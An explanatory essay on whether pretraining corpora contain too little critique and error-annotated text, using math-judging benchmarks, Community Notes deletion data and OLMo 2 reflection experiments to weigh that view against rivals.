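# Scarcity of critique and error-annotated text in pretraining corpora

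## Critique text and the task of judging an answer

A language model learns most of what it can do from its pretraining corpus, a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Some researchers suspect that this text contains many finished answers but few with the mistakes marked. If they are right, this may be why models that write fluent answers are often worse than expected at judging whether an answer is good.

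Training on the corpus works by prediction. The text reaches the model as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the model's parameters so that the token which did come next gets a higher probability. For a text with tokens x₁ to x_T, training minimizes

−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

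A sentence counts the same in that sum whether it is true or false, and the model learns to tell the difference only insofar as doing so helps it predict what people write next. A model that has gone through only this stage is called a base model. The chatbots that most people use have had further training.

### One wrong solution in five forms

A school buys 7 boxes of 24 pencils each and gives away 50 pencils. How many pencils are left? The right answer is 118. A corpus might contain a wrong solution to this problem in any of these forms.

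| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Bare | Step 1: The school buys 7 × 24 pencils. Step 2: 7 × 24 = 148. Step 3: 148 − 50 = 98, so 98 pencils are left. |
| With a verdict | The same three steps, then: "Wrong. 0 points." |
| With step-level labels | Step 1: right. Step 2: wrong. Step 3: wrong. |
| With a critique | The same three steps, then: "Step 2 is wrong. 7 × 20 is 140 and 7 × 4 is 28, which makes 168. You added 8 where you should have added 28." |
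| With a correction | The same three steps, then: "7 × 24 = 168, and 168 − 50 = 118, so 118 pencils are left." |

A verdict is a judgment that an answer is right or wrong, or a grade, given without reasons. A step-level label is a verdict on a single step. A critique is an explanation of what is wrong or right in the answer and why. A correction is the right working, with or without any mention of the error. Error-annotated text is any text in which the error is left in and marked, whether or not it is also corrected.

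Nothing in the bare solution marks 148 as an error, and training on it only makes a model slightly more likely to write 148 after "7 × 24 =".

### Four tasks and how to score them

Someone checking the pencil solution might detect that the answer is wrong, locate the first error (in step 2), explain the error (the missing 20), or repair the solution so that it ends in 118. Here, "judging" means the first three. It is quite easy to do some of these tasks without the others. For example, a person with the answer key can detect the error without locating it, and someone who solves the problem from scratch can repair the solution without having read it.

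Detection looks easy to score, since one need only compare the model's verdict with a human's and count the matches. But the raw count can flatter a useless judge. In the sample that *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) uses, only about 30% of the proofs pass, so a judge that fails every proof without reading it already agrees with the human pass/fail decision 71.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce, which leaves any such constant judge with a score of 0. Other benchmarks keep two accuracies apart, the true positive rate (TPR, the share of right answers that the judge accepts) and the true negative rate (TNR, the share of wrong answers that it rejects), and then take their harmonic mean:

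balanced F1 = 2 · TPR · TNR / (TPR + TNR).

A judge that accepts everything has a TPR of 100 and a TNR of 0, so its balanced F1 is 0, compared with 50 for a judge that tosses a coin.

Mathematical olympiads award partial credit, usually from 0 to 7 points, so a grader can be slightly or badly wrong. Quadratic weighted kappa accounts for this by modifying Cohen's kappa to weight each disagreement by the square of its size. Giving 7 points to a proof worth 1 therefore counts 36 times as heavily as giving it 2. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

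The standard set-up for locating errors comes from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. The model must name the earliest wrong step or return −1 if it finds none. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on the faulty solutions and its accuracy on the error-free ones.

Zheng and colleagues mark only the earliest error because they regard the status of later steps that depend on it as debatable. Step 3 of the pencil solution, for example, subtracts correctly from a false number. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the stricter rule of competition marking, which counts any step that rests on a mistake as wrong. The labels in the table above follow that rule. Long proofs often contain a trivial slip well before the flaw that invalidates them, and a judge who stops at the slip misses that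 flaw. The annotators for *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore read each proof to the end and record the first fatal error separately from errors that a small fix would correct.

Explanation is the hardest of the four to score because there is no single right critique to compare with. Kong and colleagues gave a second model the experts' own analysis of each proof and had it rate how closely the critique under test matched that analysis. Its ratings agreed with those of human experts 96.7% of the time, but the method needs an expert analysis of every proof in the set.

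An easier method, used in the early benchmark CriticBench, is to score a critique by whether its verdict is right. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, had people rate such critiques and found that the verdict misrepresented the quality of about four in ten, with 26.0% poor despite a right verdict and 14.6% good despite a wrong one.

Their alternative is to score a critique by the correction it leads to. The model that writes the critique, called the critic, is given a question and an existing solution, and writes a critique followed by a corrected solution. The critique gets credit if the corrected solution ends in the right answer, and the critic's score is the share of questions on which this happens. On the pencil problem, a critique that places the error in step 1 and leads to a new wrong number gets no credit, however well it reads. The existing solution may come from another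 model or from the critic itself, and the cycle of critique and correction can run for several rounds.

A model that can solve the pencil problem could exploit this scoring method by ignoring the wrong solution, writing any critique it likes and answering 118. Tang and colleagues tuned their prompt to discourage this and added a check for solutions written from scratch, but this kind of score probably can't fully separate a good critic from a good solver. The method also needs questions with a definite final answer, which rules out most proofs. Where such an answer exists, scoring a repair only requires checking the new answer against the key.

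### How well current models judge

Strong models now judge answers well when the problem is at school or ordinary competition level. They also judge well with a reference solution and a marking scheme, if only the average grade over many proofs matters. They are much worse at rejecting a plausible but flawed proof in advanced mathematics, saying where it fails, or deciding on partial credit with nothing to compare the proof to.

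The evidence on ordinary problems dates back to December 2024, when Zheng and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model that reasons at length before answering, averaged 87.9 on ProcessBench. It scored 93.2 on grade-school word problems. GPT-4o, which does not reason this way, averaged 61.9, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, averaged 5.1. It would be surprising if any leading model of 2026 had trouble with the pencil problem.

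People also find the harder cases difficult. The ProcessBench annotators had doctoral-level training and reference solutions, but the first three annotators agreed on only 47.8% of the faulty solutions that the benchmark kept from its hardest subset. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions, mostly because no three out of five annotators agreed.

Pandit and colleagues used harder problems. They had three of the leading models of 2025 answer recent problems from mathematical olympiads and similar contests, and human experts spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps of the 200 solutions. GPT-5 was the best judge, with a balanced F1 of 89.5 for the verdict on a whole solution, 85.8 for labels on single steps and 69.7 for identifying the first error. Gemini 2.5 Pro was close behind on the verdict, at 85.5, but reached only 52.5 on the first error. The average solution has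 a little over nine steps, so a random guess would find the first error about one time in ten, and both models do far better than that. Still, GPT-5 scores about 20 points lower on identifying the first error than on the verdict. The weaker judges mark nearly every step as correct.

In July 2026 Kong and colleagues published scores for how well a newer generation of models judged 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-examination level. In the last column below, a model gets credit for rejecting a flawed proof only if its reasons and the location it gives for the error also agree with the experts' analysis.

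| Judge | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Invalid proofs rejected (%) | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, with location and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 78.9 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 54.4 | 51.0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted more than six in ten of the invalid proofs, so its verdicts were barely better than chance. GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones, nearly all because it was too strict about conventional omissions or notation.

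Kong and colleagues kept proofs that an automatic verifier was uncertain about and dropped those it could judge easily, so a model that scores 65 here would presumably score higher on unfiltered proofs.

A score of 65 for judging also does not show by itself that judging lags behind writing, because the two abilities are not measured on a common scale. On the companion test of proof writing, GPT-5.5 scored 64.5 at undergraduate level and 48.9 at doctoral level. The kinds of error are more informative. Only 2 of the 94 proofs that GPT-5.5 failed to write correctly had structural flaws, such as an incomplete argument, compared with 25 of the 112 invalid proofs that it accepted. The comparison is imperfect, since the proofs it judged came from a range of models that may be more prone to such flaws, but it suggests that a model can miss a mistake in another model's proof that it seldom makes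 in its own.

Kong and colleagues also trained a judge from a small open model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B. Before training, its verdicts on 94 held-out proofs scored 61.5. They trained it on roughly 2,000 expert annotations and about 1,200 repaired proofs, rewarding sound reasons as well as correct verdicts, and its score rose to 79.1. GPT-5.5 scored 70.6 on the same proofs. The result gives some support to the idea that models lack annotated errors, although this training came long after pretraining.

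Grading a solution is harder than judging it right or wrong. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 human-graded solutions to olympiad problems. The model sees only the problem and the solution, and must classify the solution as correct, almost correct, partial or incorrect. The four classes are roughly equal in size, so guessing gives about 25% accuracy. The best model, OpenAI's o3, reached 54.0%.

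Luong and colleagues report a much more favorable result in the same work. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and grading guidelines, then averaged its grades for each of 14 models over 30 problems. These averages correlated with human grades at 0.93 on the advanced problems and 0.96 on the basic ones, but averaging hides errors on individual proofs. According to *Hyperagents* (2026), this grader recognized 91.67% of fully correct proofs but tended to push middling ones to the extremes of the scale, and it graded 98 almost-correct proofs as correct. Model judges are often too generous. *QEDBENCH* (2026) found inflated grades for university-level proofs, and the judges' slight preference for work from their own model family was far too small to explain the inflation.

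More recent work on grading supports the same conclusion. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) deliberately inserted errors into correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Because the location and nature of such errors are known in advance, the correct grade is easier to determine. Two human graders agreed at a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76. All 14 models in the main comparison stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 without them.

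The test has only 48 solutions, so small differences mean little. Pandit and colleagues also avoid inserted errors because such errors may not resemble the mistakes that models make unprompted. Even less material is available for research mathematics. The benchmark in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses 24 errors in 16 proofs.

Human graders often disagree with each other, so it would be unfair to hold any of these models to a standard of 100%. The two graders in the study by Ospanov and colleagues gave exactly the same mark 58% of the time. For research-level proofs, *IMProofBench* (2025) reports that human graders agreed exactly in 56.2% of comparisons, on a scale with only four grades, and within one point in 89.6%. Disagreement between experts therefore explains some of the gap between models and experts, but not why a model accepts most of the invalid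 proofs it grades.

Models that can write many advanced proofs still accept many flawed ones. According to the data-composition explanation, this is because pretraining corpora hold many finished answers but few marked errors, graded solutions or explicit verdicts, so models get far more practice at producing answers than at judging them. The two main competing views are that pretraining corpora already teach error detection and that problem-solving ability limits judging.

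## The view that missing critique text makes models weak judges

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed a data-composition explanation for why a model that can find a mistake in its finished answer does not correct the mistake as soon as it makes it. They conjectured that the corpus contains almost no examples of such corrections, since "people are unlikely to write an erroneous sentence followed by immediate correction" in an internet article. An author who notices a mistake deletes it before publishing, so it never enters the training data.

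Several papers describe related gaps in training data. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) write in *Stream of Search (SoS)* that models are "rarely shown fruitful mistakes while training", because most training data records the outcome of a decision and leaves out the process. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, describe web text as the compressed end product of a longer train of thought. The survey *GPTEval* (2023) gives a possible reason why GPT models fail on some questions that people find easy: pretraining taught them "what is right" while neglecting "what is wrong". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that statements in the corpus come without true-or-false labels, which makes it much harder to learn to tell valid statements from invalid ones.

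Web text is full of false statements, so pretraining certainly exposes a model to errors, and the blunt version of this view can't be quite right. In the more careful version, the problem is that most of those errors aren't marked as errors. In the pencil example, the corpus has many bare solutions and few of the other four forms.

Ye and colleagues study correction in mid-answer, Gandhi and colleagues study search, and OpenAI studies false statements of fact. None of them studies judging itself. The conclusion that missing critique text makes models weak judges requires a further claim, that a model trained on few examples of people catching errors will be bad at catching errors itself. That claim is plausible, but it needs a mechanism.

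### How errors and verdicts drop out of public text

Nobody can count the errors that authors delete before publishing. Deletion after publication is easier to study, and the social network X is a useful source of data. Its users can write a short correction, called a Community Note, for a misleading post. X displays the note under the post if other users' ratings give it a helpfulness score of at least 0.4.

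*Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (2024) compares posts on either side of that threshold. Of the posts with notes scoring between 0.40 and 0.41, 15.8% had disappeared, compared with 8.6% of posts with notes scoring between 0.38 and 0.39. Posts this close to the threshold should be similar apart from the note, so the note probably explains most of the difference. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) uses the same threshold and estimates a 103.4% increase in the odds of deletion. The two results agree, since going from 8.6% to 15.8% roughly doubles the odds. However, X does not release deletion times, so some of these posts may have been deleted before the note appeared.

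*Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* reports that public notes also speed up retractions. According to the University of Rochester's summary of the study, users were 32% more likely to delete a post with a public note than one with only private notes.

Each such deletion hides both the error and its correction. But the same figures count against the view, because about 84% of the posts just above the threshold stayed up.

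Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, rewards deletion. Meta Server Fault, one of its smaller sites, lists a badge for deleting one's own post when its score is −3 or lower. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) notes that deleted answers are missing from the public copy of the network's data. Of the 3.55 million answers it tracked from the September 2023 copy, only 4,663, or about 0.13%, had gone by April 2024. This comparison misses answers that users deleted before the first copy was made, so the true share must be higher.

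Programmers also leave a good deal of criticism in place. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (2019) examined answers that someone had noted as out of date and found that less than 27.4% were later updated. Most therefore remained uncorrected alongside the criticism, the sort of pairing that is rare according to this view. The answers were also marked as accepted in 44.1% of cases, so a reader could find two conflicting verdicts on one page. An out-of-date answer may once have been right, and people may treat errors of reasoning differently. But 58.4% of the answers drew the complaint within 24 hours of being posted, which suggests that many were faulty from the start.

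Even where a record of an error exists, it may not reach a corpus. In *PEER*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a model on the whole process of writing, including drafts, suggestions and revisions. They complained that existing models learn to generate "only the final result", and they found edit histories hard to obtain from web crawls, the main source of text for language models. Only Wikipedia came close to what they needed, because it keeps past versions of each article along with the editors' comments. Yet Wikipedia's database download page recommends that most users download a file that contains only current revisions and omits talk pages, where editors argue about an article's faults.

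Schick and colleagues then dropped every edit that someone had later reverted, to remove vandalism and other low-quality edits. This was sensible, but a reversion is also an unusually clear judgment, and this kind of cleaning discards the judgment along with the bad edit.

Other verdicts never become public. A teacher hands marked homework back to the pupil, and a firm's comments on its own drafts stay inside the firm. This part of the case rests on common experience, since text that no outsider has seen is hard to count. Community Notes offer a partial measure of a similar case. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* reports that only 11.3% of notes reach the status X requires for display, so people who only read the posts never see most of the corrections that users write.

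Most right answers also carry no verdict, because a reader who finds nothing wrong with a worked solution usually moves on without writing "this is correct". Deletion removes errors along with the judgment "wrong", while this silence leaves the judgment "right" unwritten. Without a count, one can't say which judgment is more common in the text that remains.

### From missing text to weak judging

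Suppose that a text contains a problem x, an attempt a and a verdict v. The training loss on that text splits into three parts:

−log p(x, a, v) = −log p(x) − log p(a | x) − log p(v | x, a).

The second part trains the model to write attempts, and the third trains it to judge them. A bare solution has no third part, so it gives the model more practice at writing solutions but no direct practice at judging them. When a user later shows the model the pencil solution and asks whether it is right, the model must estimate p(wrong | x, a), which only texts with all three parts have directly trained it to do.

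It helps to write the estimate as odds, using Bayes' rule:

p(wrong | x, a) / p(right | x, a) = [p(wrong | x) / p(right | x)] × [p(a | x, wrong) / p(a | x, right)].

The first factor on the right is the base rate, or how often the verdict on such a problem is "wrong" before anyone looks at the attempt. The second is how much more common an attempt like this one is among wrong attempts than among right ones. A model doesn't have to calculate this way, but a good judge must reach roughly the same answer.

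A set of 100 triples of problem, attempt and verdict, with 90 approvals and 10 rejections, is enough to estimate the base rate of approval to within about three percentage points. But a model can learn what wrong attempts look like from only 10 examples in that set. If a thousand irrelevant features, such as a short last line or the use of a certain word, each occur in half of all attempts, about one of them will appear in all 10 wrong attempts by chance and look like a sign of error.

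A critique narrows down why a solution was marked wrong much faster than a grade does. The grade "Wrong. 0 points" on the pencil solution could mean that any of the three steps is wrong, or that the marker disliked the layout. The critique identifies the missing 20 in step 2. Proponents of this view therefore put more weight on missing critiques than on missing grades.

A model that has learned only the base rate assigns a probability of 0.9 to "right" for every answer in a balanced test of 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones. If it always gives the more likely verdict, it approves all 100. Its accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing, and its balanced F1 is 0. On a test with the same mix as its training set, its accuracy would have been 90%.

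A model that has learned a real sign of error may do no better. Suppose that 60% of wrong attempts do a long multiplication without showing the working, and that only 10% of right attempts do so. Because approvals outnumber rejections nine to one, this cue appears in 6 wrong attempts and 9 right ones in the set of 100. When the model sees the cue, it should therefore put the chance of an error at 6 in 15, or 40%, and approve.

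| What the judge has learned | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of 90 approvals in 100; gives the likelier verdict | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| The same base rate; picks verdicts at random in that ratio | 90 | 10 | 18 |
| The same base rate and the cue; gives the likelier verdict | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| The cue, from a set with equal numbers of each verdict | 90 | 60 | 72 |

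The last two judges have learned the same cue, and their scores of 0 and 72 differ only because of the mix of verdicts. A skewed set can therefore hide what a model has learned, but the resulting lean toward one verdict is fairly easy to correct. The third judge would score 72 with no more training text if it were told to reject whenever the chance of an error exceeded 10%. Builders of critique datasets address the problem in the training data. *Digital Socrates* (2023), which presents two small models that critique explanations, capped critiques that found no flaw at half of the training data.

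In the test by Kong and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 behaved as though it had such a lean, but GPT-5.5 did not. The lean may not come from pretraining, since the later training that turns a base model into a helpful assistant could also make it too agreeable.

### What the view predicts

If the view is right, models' ability to judge should lag furthest behind their ability to write in fields where critique is rarest. The gap should be smaller for code, which programmers criticize in public, than for work that experts assess only in private. Models should also be worse at explaining errors than at detecting them, because explanations take more effort to write than bare verdicts and are presumably rarer.

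Even the best judges do worse at explaining and locating errors than at giving a verdict alone. This fits the view but is weak evidence for it, because locating an error would be harder than detecting one even if the training corpus were full of critiques.

Comparisons between fields have a similar problem. Research mathematics has few public critiques partly because its proofs are so difficult that few people can critique them, and that difficulty would also make them hard for a model to judge. A fair test would compare how well a model judges work in two fields where it solves problems about equally well, one with plenty of public critique and one with little.

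The view predicts that adding critique text to pretraining should improve judging more than adding the same amount of correct solutions. An experiment could test this by training two copies of a model on the same corpus, adding critiques for one and solutions for the other, and having both judge the same answers.

The texts being compared have to match in how they were produced as well as in amount. Ruan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write out the reasoning that web documents about mathematics leave unstated, then trained a small model on documents with these additions. It scored 25.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 5.7% for a model trained on the raw documents. Training on step-by-step paraphrases of the documents already gave 19.4%, so about 70% of the gain came without the specific additions being tested. Comparing machine-written critiques with raw web solutions could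 likewise overstate how much the critique content helps.

Existing experiments mostly measure how well models solve problems rather than how well they judge answers. Gandhi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. One model saw only optimal solutions to 500,000 puzzles. The other saw records of searches, including dead ends, and only about 57% of those searches ended in a solution. The model trained on searches solved 51.27% of new puzzles, while the model trained on optimal solutions solved 25.73%. This large gap favors showing models some mistakes, but the experiment did not test whether either model could judge an answer. The main results with retry data, solutions in which a wrong step is immediately followed by a retraction and the right step, also measure problem solving.

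A later study, *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025), comes somewhat closer. Gandhi and colleagues trained two base models of similar size on Countdown with the same reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already checked its intermediate results and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama. Gandhi and colleagues then continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web text filtered to favor these habits, after which Llama improved as much as Qwen under the same reinforcement learning.

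So the mix of text in pretraining can affect whether a model checks its own work, which is at least related to judging. But the filter also selected for planning habits unrelated to errors, and the final score again measured puzzle solving.

### Objections

A small share of a vast corpus may still be a large amount. If one token in 100,000 belonged to a critique, a corpus of ten trillion tokens would hold 100 million tokens of critique, or a million critiques of 100 tokens each. Kong and colleagues needed only a few thousand annotations and repaired proofs to improve their judge markedly. A defender of the view would have to argue that most of the million critiques are poor, concern the wrong subjects, or teach little when spread so thinly through the corpus.

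Labels also have limits. OpenAI gives the example of pet photographs labeled with each animal's birthday. Birthdays follow no pattern visible in the photographs, so a model would keep making errors however many labels it had. The research paper behind OpenAI's post, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), traces errors of this sort to the basic task of fitting a model to the distribution of text. Learning whether a claim about one arbitrary fact is correct would hardly help a model judge a claim about another. The objection has less force for mathematics, where a model can use the same rule to check different multiplications.

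More seriously, a model may learn to judge answers from text that never labels them right or wrong. A model that has read many correct multiplications will give 168 a high probability after "7 × 24 =" and 148 a low one. The low probability is a sign that 148 is wrong, and the model learned to assign it from finished answers alone.

Some of the best evidence for this comes from Ye and colleagues, whose conjecture is the starting point for the view. They took models trained only on correct solutions to artificial word problems. By adjusting a small number of parameters, they got such a model to detect errors in its solution steps with over 99% accuracy. They concluded that error detection is easy and that a model that has never seen a mistake almost has the skill.

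The setting was tightly controlled, with program-generated problems and one main kind of error. Ye and colleagues also describe GPT-4o judging a faulty solution correct even after they had pointed out the wrong line. If real models resemble the artificial ones, training on the corpus has enabled them to detect errors but not to report them, and a modest amount of later training should enable them to do so.

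## The view that pretraining corpora already teach error detection

A rival to the data-composition explanation holds that ordinary pretraining text teaches a model to notice errors no matter how few critiques it contains, and that a shortage of critiques therefore can't be the main reason models judge badly. This view extends the finding of Ye and colleagues from artificial word problems to real models.

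Most of the evidence concerns reflection, the ability to notice or repair an error in reasoning already written. Many researchers had credited reflection to the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Shah, Rushton and colleagues at Essential AI looked for it in models partway through pretraining (*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, 2025).

### Recovering from wrong reasoning

Shah and colleagues tested 40 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at intervals during training) from OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The Allen Institute for AI, which developed OLMo 2, publishes the checkpoints and the training data. The earliest checkpoint tested had been trained on 38 billion tokens and the latest on about 6 trillion.

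Each test item consists of a question, wrong reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, and the cue "Wait,". The checkpoint continues the text and succeeds if it ends with the right answer.

In one setting, another model, DeepSeek-V3, produced the wrong reasoning from the correct solutions in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. It turned each solution into a short program, inserted an error and turned the program back into prose. The seven kinds of error included changing a starting quantity, dropping a necessary step and adding a needless one. Applying all seven to 1,319 problems and discarding the 163 cases in which the final answer stayed the same left 9,070 items.

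The other task sets needed different methods. For CruxEval, a set of puzzles about short Python programs, GPT-4o wrote reasoning toward an answer that fails the program's test, and Shah and colleagues removed any reasoning that contained the right answer or an admission of error. For BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a mixed collection of reasoning tasks, they used DeepSeek-V3's failures and had it write wrong reasoning for the questions it had answered correctly. TriviaQA items contain a misleading passage on a similar subject and a wrong answer taken from another question, but no faulty reasoning.

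In the second setting, the wrong reasoning is the model's own. For each model size, Shah and colleagues kept only the questions that every checkpoint had answered wrongly, so that all the checkpoints faced the same test. This left between 41 and 988 questions per set.

One GSM8K-style question asks how much Mark paid for a car radiator and three hours of a mechanic's work. The wrong solution calculates $80 for the part and $150 for the labor, then gives the total as $80. A 7-billion-parameter checkpoint, less than a tenth of the way through pretraining, continued from the word "Wait," by writing that 80 was not the answer, that it had left out the mechanic, and that the total was $230.

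The table shows how many of the 40 checkpoints recovered at least once on each task set, and the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of pretraining compute. Shah and colleagues estimate this compute as 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Task set | Checkpoints that recovered, others' errors | Checkpoints that recovered, own errors | Correlation with log compute, others' errors | Correlation with log compute, own errors |
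|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 40 | 35 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| CruxEval, finding an input | 31 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| CruxEval, predicting the output | 40 | 22 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| GSM8K | 40 | 28 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| GSM8K-Platinum (a cleaned version) | 40 | 26 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| TriviaQA | 40 | 22 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Total or mean | 231 of 240 | 154 of 240 | 0.76 | 0.36 |

After 198 billion tokens, about 5% of its pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model was already recovering from errors in mathematics, code, and verbal and logical reasoning. One of its answers at that stage began "Wait, we forgot the cow!" Shah and colleagues were surprised to see "such levels of explicit self-reflection" in models that learned from "organic web datasets".

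### What a recovery shows

A checkpoint counts as having recovered if it succeeds on a single question, so it could fail 6,510 of the 6,511 questions in the BBH set for others' errors and still count. On the 7-billion-parameter model's 712 BBH questions for its own errors, a checkpoint with a 1% chance of getting each one right would count more than 99.9% of the time. Some questions are also easy to get right by accident, because seven of BBH's 27 subtasks offer only two answers and a model given the wrong one can succeed by switching.

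Shah and colleagues also write that models show at least some ability to correct themselves in "about 64.2% of task attempts". This figure is the share of checkpoint and task set pairs that had at least one success (154 of 240). The share of their own errors that the models repair could be far lower.

The correlations are better evidence, since they show that accuracy on others' errors rises as pretraining goes on. But a model can reach the right answer without detecting an error, by ignoring the wrong reasoning and solving the problem afresh. Shah and colleagues count such cases as "implicit reflection", stipulating that any right answer after wrong reasoning results from reflection, even if the model doesn't mention an error. Tang and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they scored critiques by the corrections that followed. Longer pretraining also makes models better at solving problems,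 so the rise in accuracy could come from that instead of from better error detection.

Shah and colleagues have a partial reply. They used DeepSeek-V3 to pick out responses that explicitly acknowledge an error. Checked against human labels, at least 95% of the responses it picked did acknowledge one, though it missed between 24% and 39% of those that did. On the two GSM8K sets, accuracy with an explicit acknowledgment rose steadily with compute (a correlation of 0.86), while accuracy without one didn't rise. If the models were only getting better at solving problems afresh, one would expect more right answers that don't mention an error.

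However, a model can detect that something is wrong without finding the error. Another item, which Shah and colleagues print as an example of explicit reflection, is to calculate how many trucks are needed to carry 80 flagstones of 75 pounds each if each truck can carry 2,000 pounds. The wrong solution leaves out the multiplication by 80 and arrives at 0.0375 trucks. After "Wait,", the model generated a statement that 0.0375 is not a whole number, "rounded down" and answered 0.037 trucks. Of the four tasks from the first section, it completed only the first, detecting that the answer was wrong, and did not locate, explain or repair the error.

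Even the detection is doubtful, because the cue itself suggests an error. In ordinary writing, "Wait," after a claim usually introduces an objection, so a model that has learned this pattern will tend to object whether or not the claim is correct. Given the pencil solution and the cue, it may write "98 is not the answer" without computing that 7 × 24 is 168.

To examine the role of the cue, Shah and colleagues also ran GSM8K-Platinum with no cue and with the cue "Wait, I made a mistake". They found that accuracy with the plain "Wait," followed a simple formula:

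accuracy = e · B + (1 − e) · A.

Here e is the share of responses that explicitly acknowledge an error, B is the accuracy after "Wait, I made a mistake", and A is the accuracy of implicit reflection without any cue. So a model that acknowledges an error on its own after "Wait," does about as well as one told there is a mistake, and a model that doesn't acknowledge one does about as well as one given no cue. "Wait," helps by making the model acknowledge errors more often, and e grows with pretraining.

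That growth could mean that models are getting better at noticing errors, or only that they are more likely to object after "Wait,". Every item in the test contains a wrong answer, so a model that always objected would look perfect on it but be useless as a judge. Telling the two explanations apart would require also measuring how often the models object to correct reasoning.

The same uncertainty affects the results on models' own errors, where the rate of explicit reflection rises strongly with compute (mean correlation 0.72 over the six task sets) but accuracy rises much less. Shah and colleagues suggest that models learn to notice their own errors before they learn to correct them. This may be right, especially since the questions were chosen because every checkpoint had failed them, but a growing tendency to object would produce much the same pattern.

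Shah and colleagues also ran a test without the cue. They took the faulty GSM8K-Platinum solutions and compared the probability of the wrong final answer, which follows from the faulty reasoning, with that of the right one. The models consistently assigned the wrong answer a higher probability. The difference narrowed during pretraining and almost vanished at some checkpoints of the largest model, but it never reversed. This suggests that models tend to continue from an error once it is in the text. It does not refute the argument that a low probability can flag an error, since the models may still have assigned a low probability to the faulty step itself.

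I think the study supports the modest claim that models partway through pretraining can sometimes recover from wrong reasoning, and that they get better at this with more training. It does not measure how well they tell right answers from wrong ones.

### What the checkpoints had read

The result would be weak evidence about what ordinary text teaches if the models had already trained on worked corrections or the test problems. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data in enough detail to check. OLMo 2 models train in a long first stage on mostly web text, then in a short mid-training stage that adds 10.7 billion tokens of mathematics, much of it machine-written, along with instruction data and selected Stack Exchange questions and answers. That stage also adds the GSM8K training problems. All 40 checkpoints date from the first stage, so none had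 trained on these additions.

The first-stage data contains about 3.9 trillion tokens, over 95% of them from the web. Most of the rest is code and academic papers. Two specialized mathematical sources, OpenWebMath and Algebraic Stack, add 24 billion tokens, or about 0.6% of the total. If the sources were evenly mixed, only about 1.2 billion of the first 198 billion tokens used to train the 7-billion-parameter model came from these two.

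The web text comes from *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), which built its dataset from pages that the archive Common Crawl had collected before 2023. The text therefore predates nearly all chatbot-written text on the web. It may still contain some test questions, because Li and colleagues released tools for removing them but did not remove them from the raw collection.

"Organic" is a little generous, though, because Li and colleagues kept only pages that a classifier rated highly. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), they trained this classifier to favor text resembling two sources: a synthetic collection of instructions and responses, and the best-rated answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. People wrote most of the pages, but the filter selected those that look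 like good answers to questions. The models may therefore have seen more explanation than a random sample of the web would contain, but it is much less clear whether they saw more criticism of wrong answers.

The models may have learned to recover from errors without critiques, as in the artificial setting of Ye and colleagues, or the web text may have contained enough arguments, corrections and second thoughts to teach them. If the second explanation is right, pretraining corpora contain enough critique to teach some error recovery, though more might teach it better. Shah and colleagues never varied the training data, so their experiment can't show which explanation is right. They leave it to later work to find which kinds of text promote reflection.

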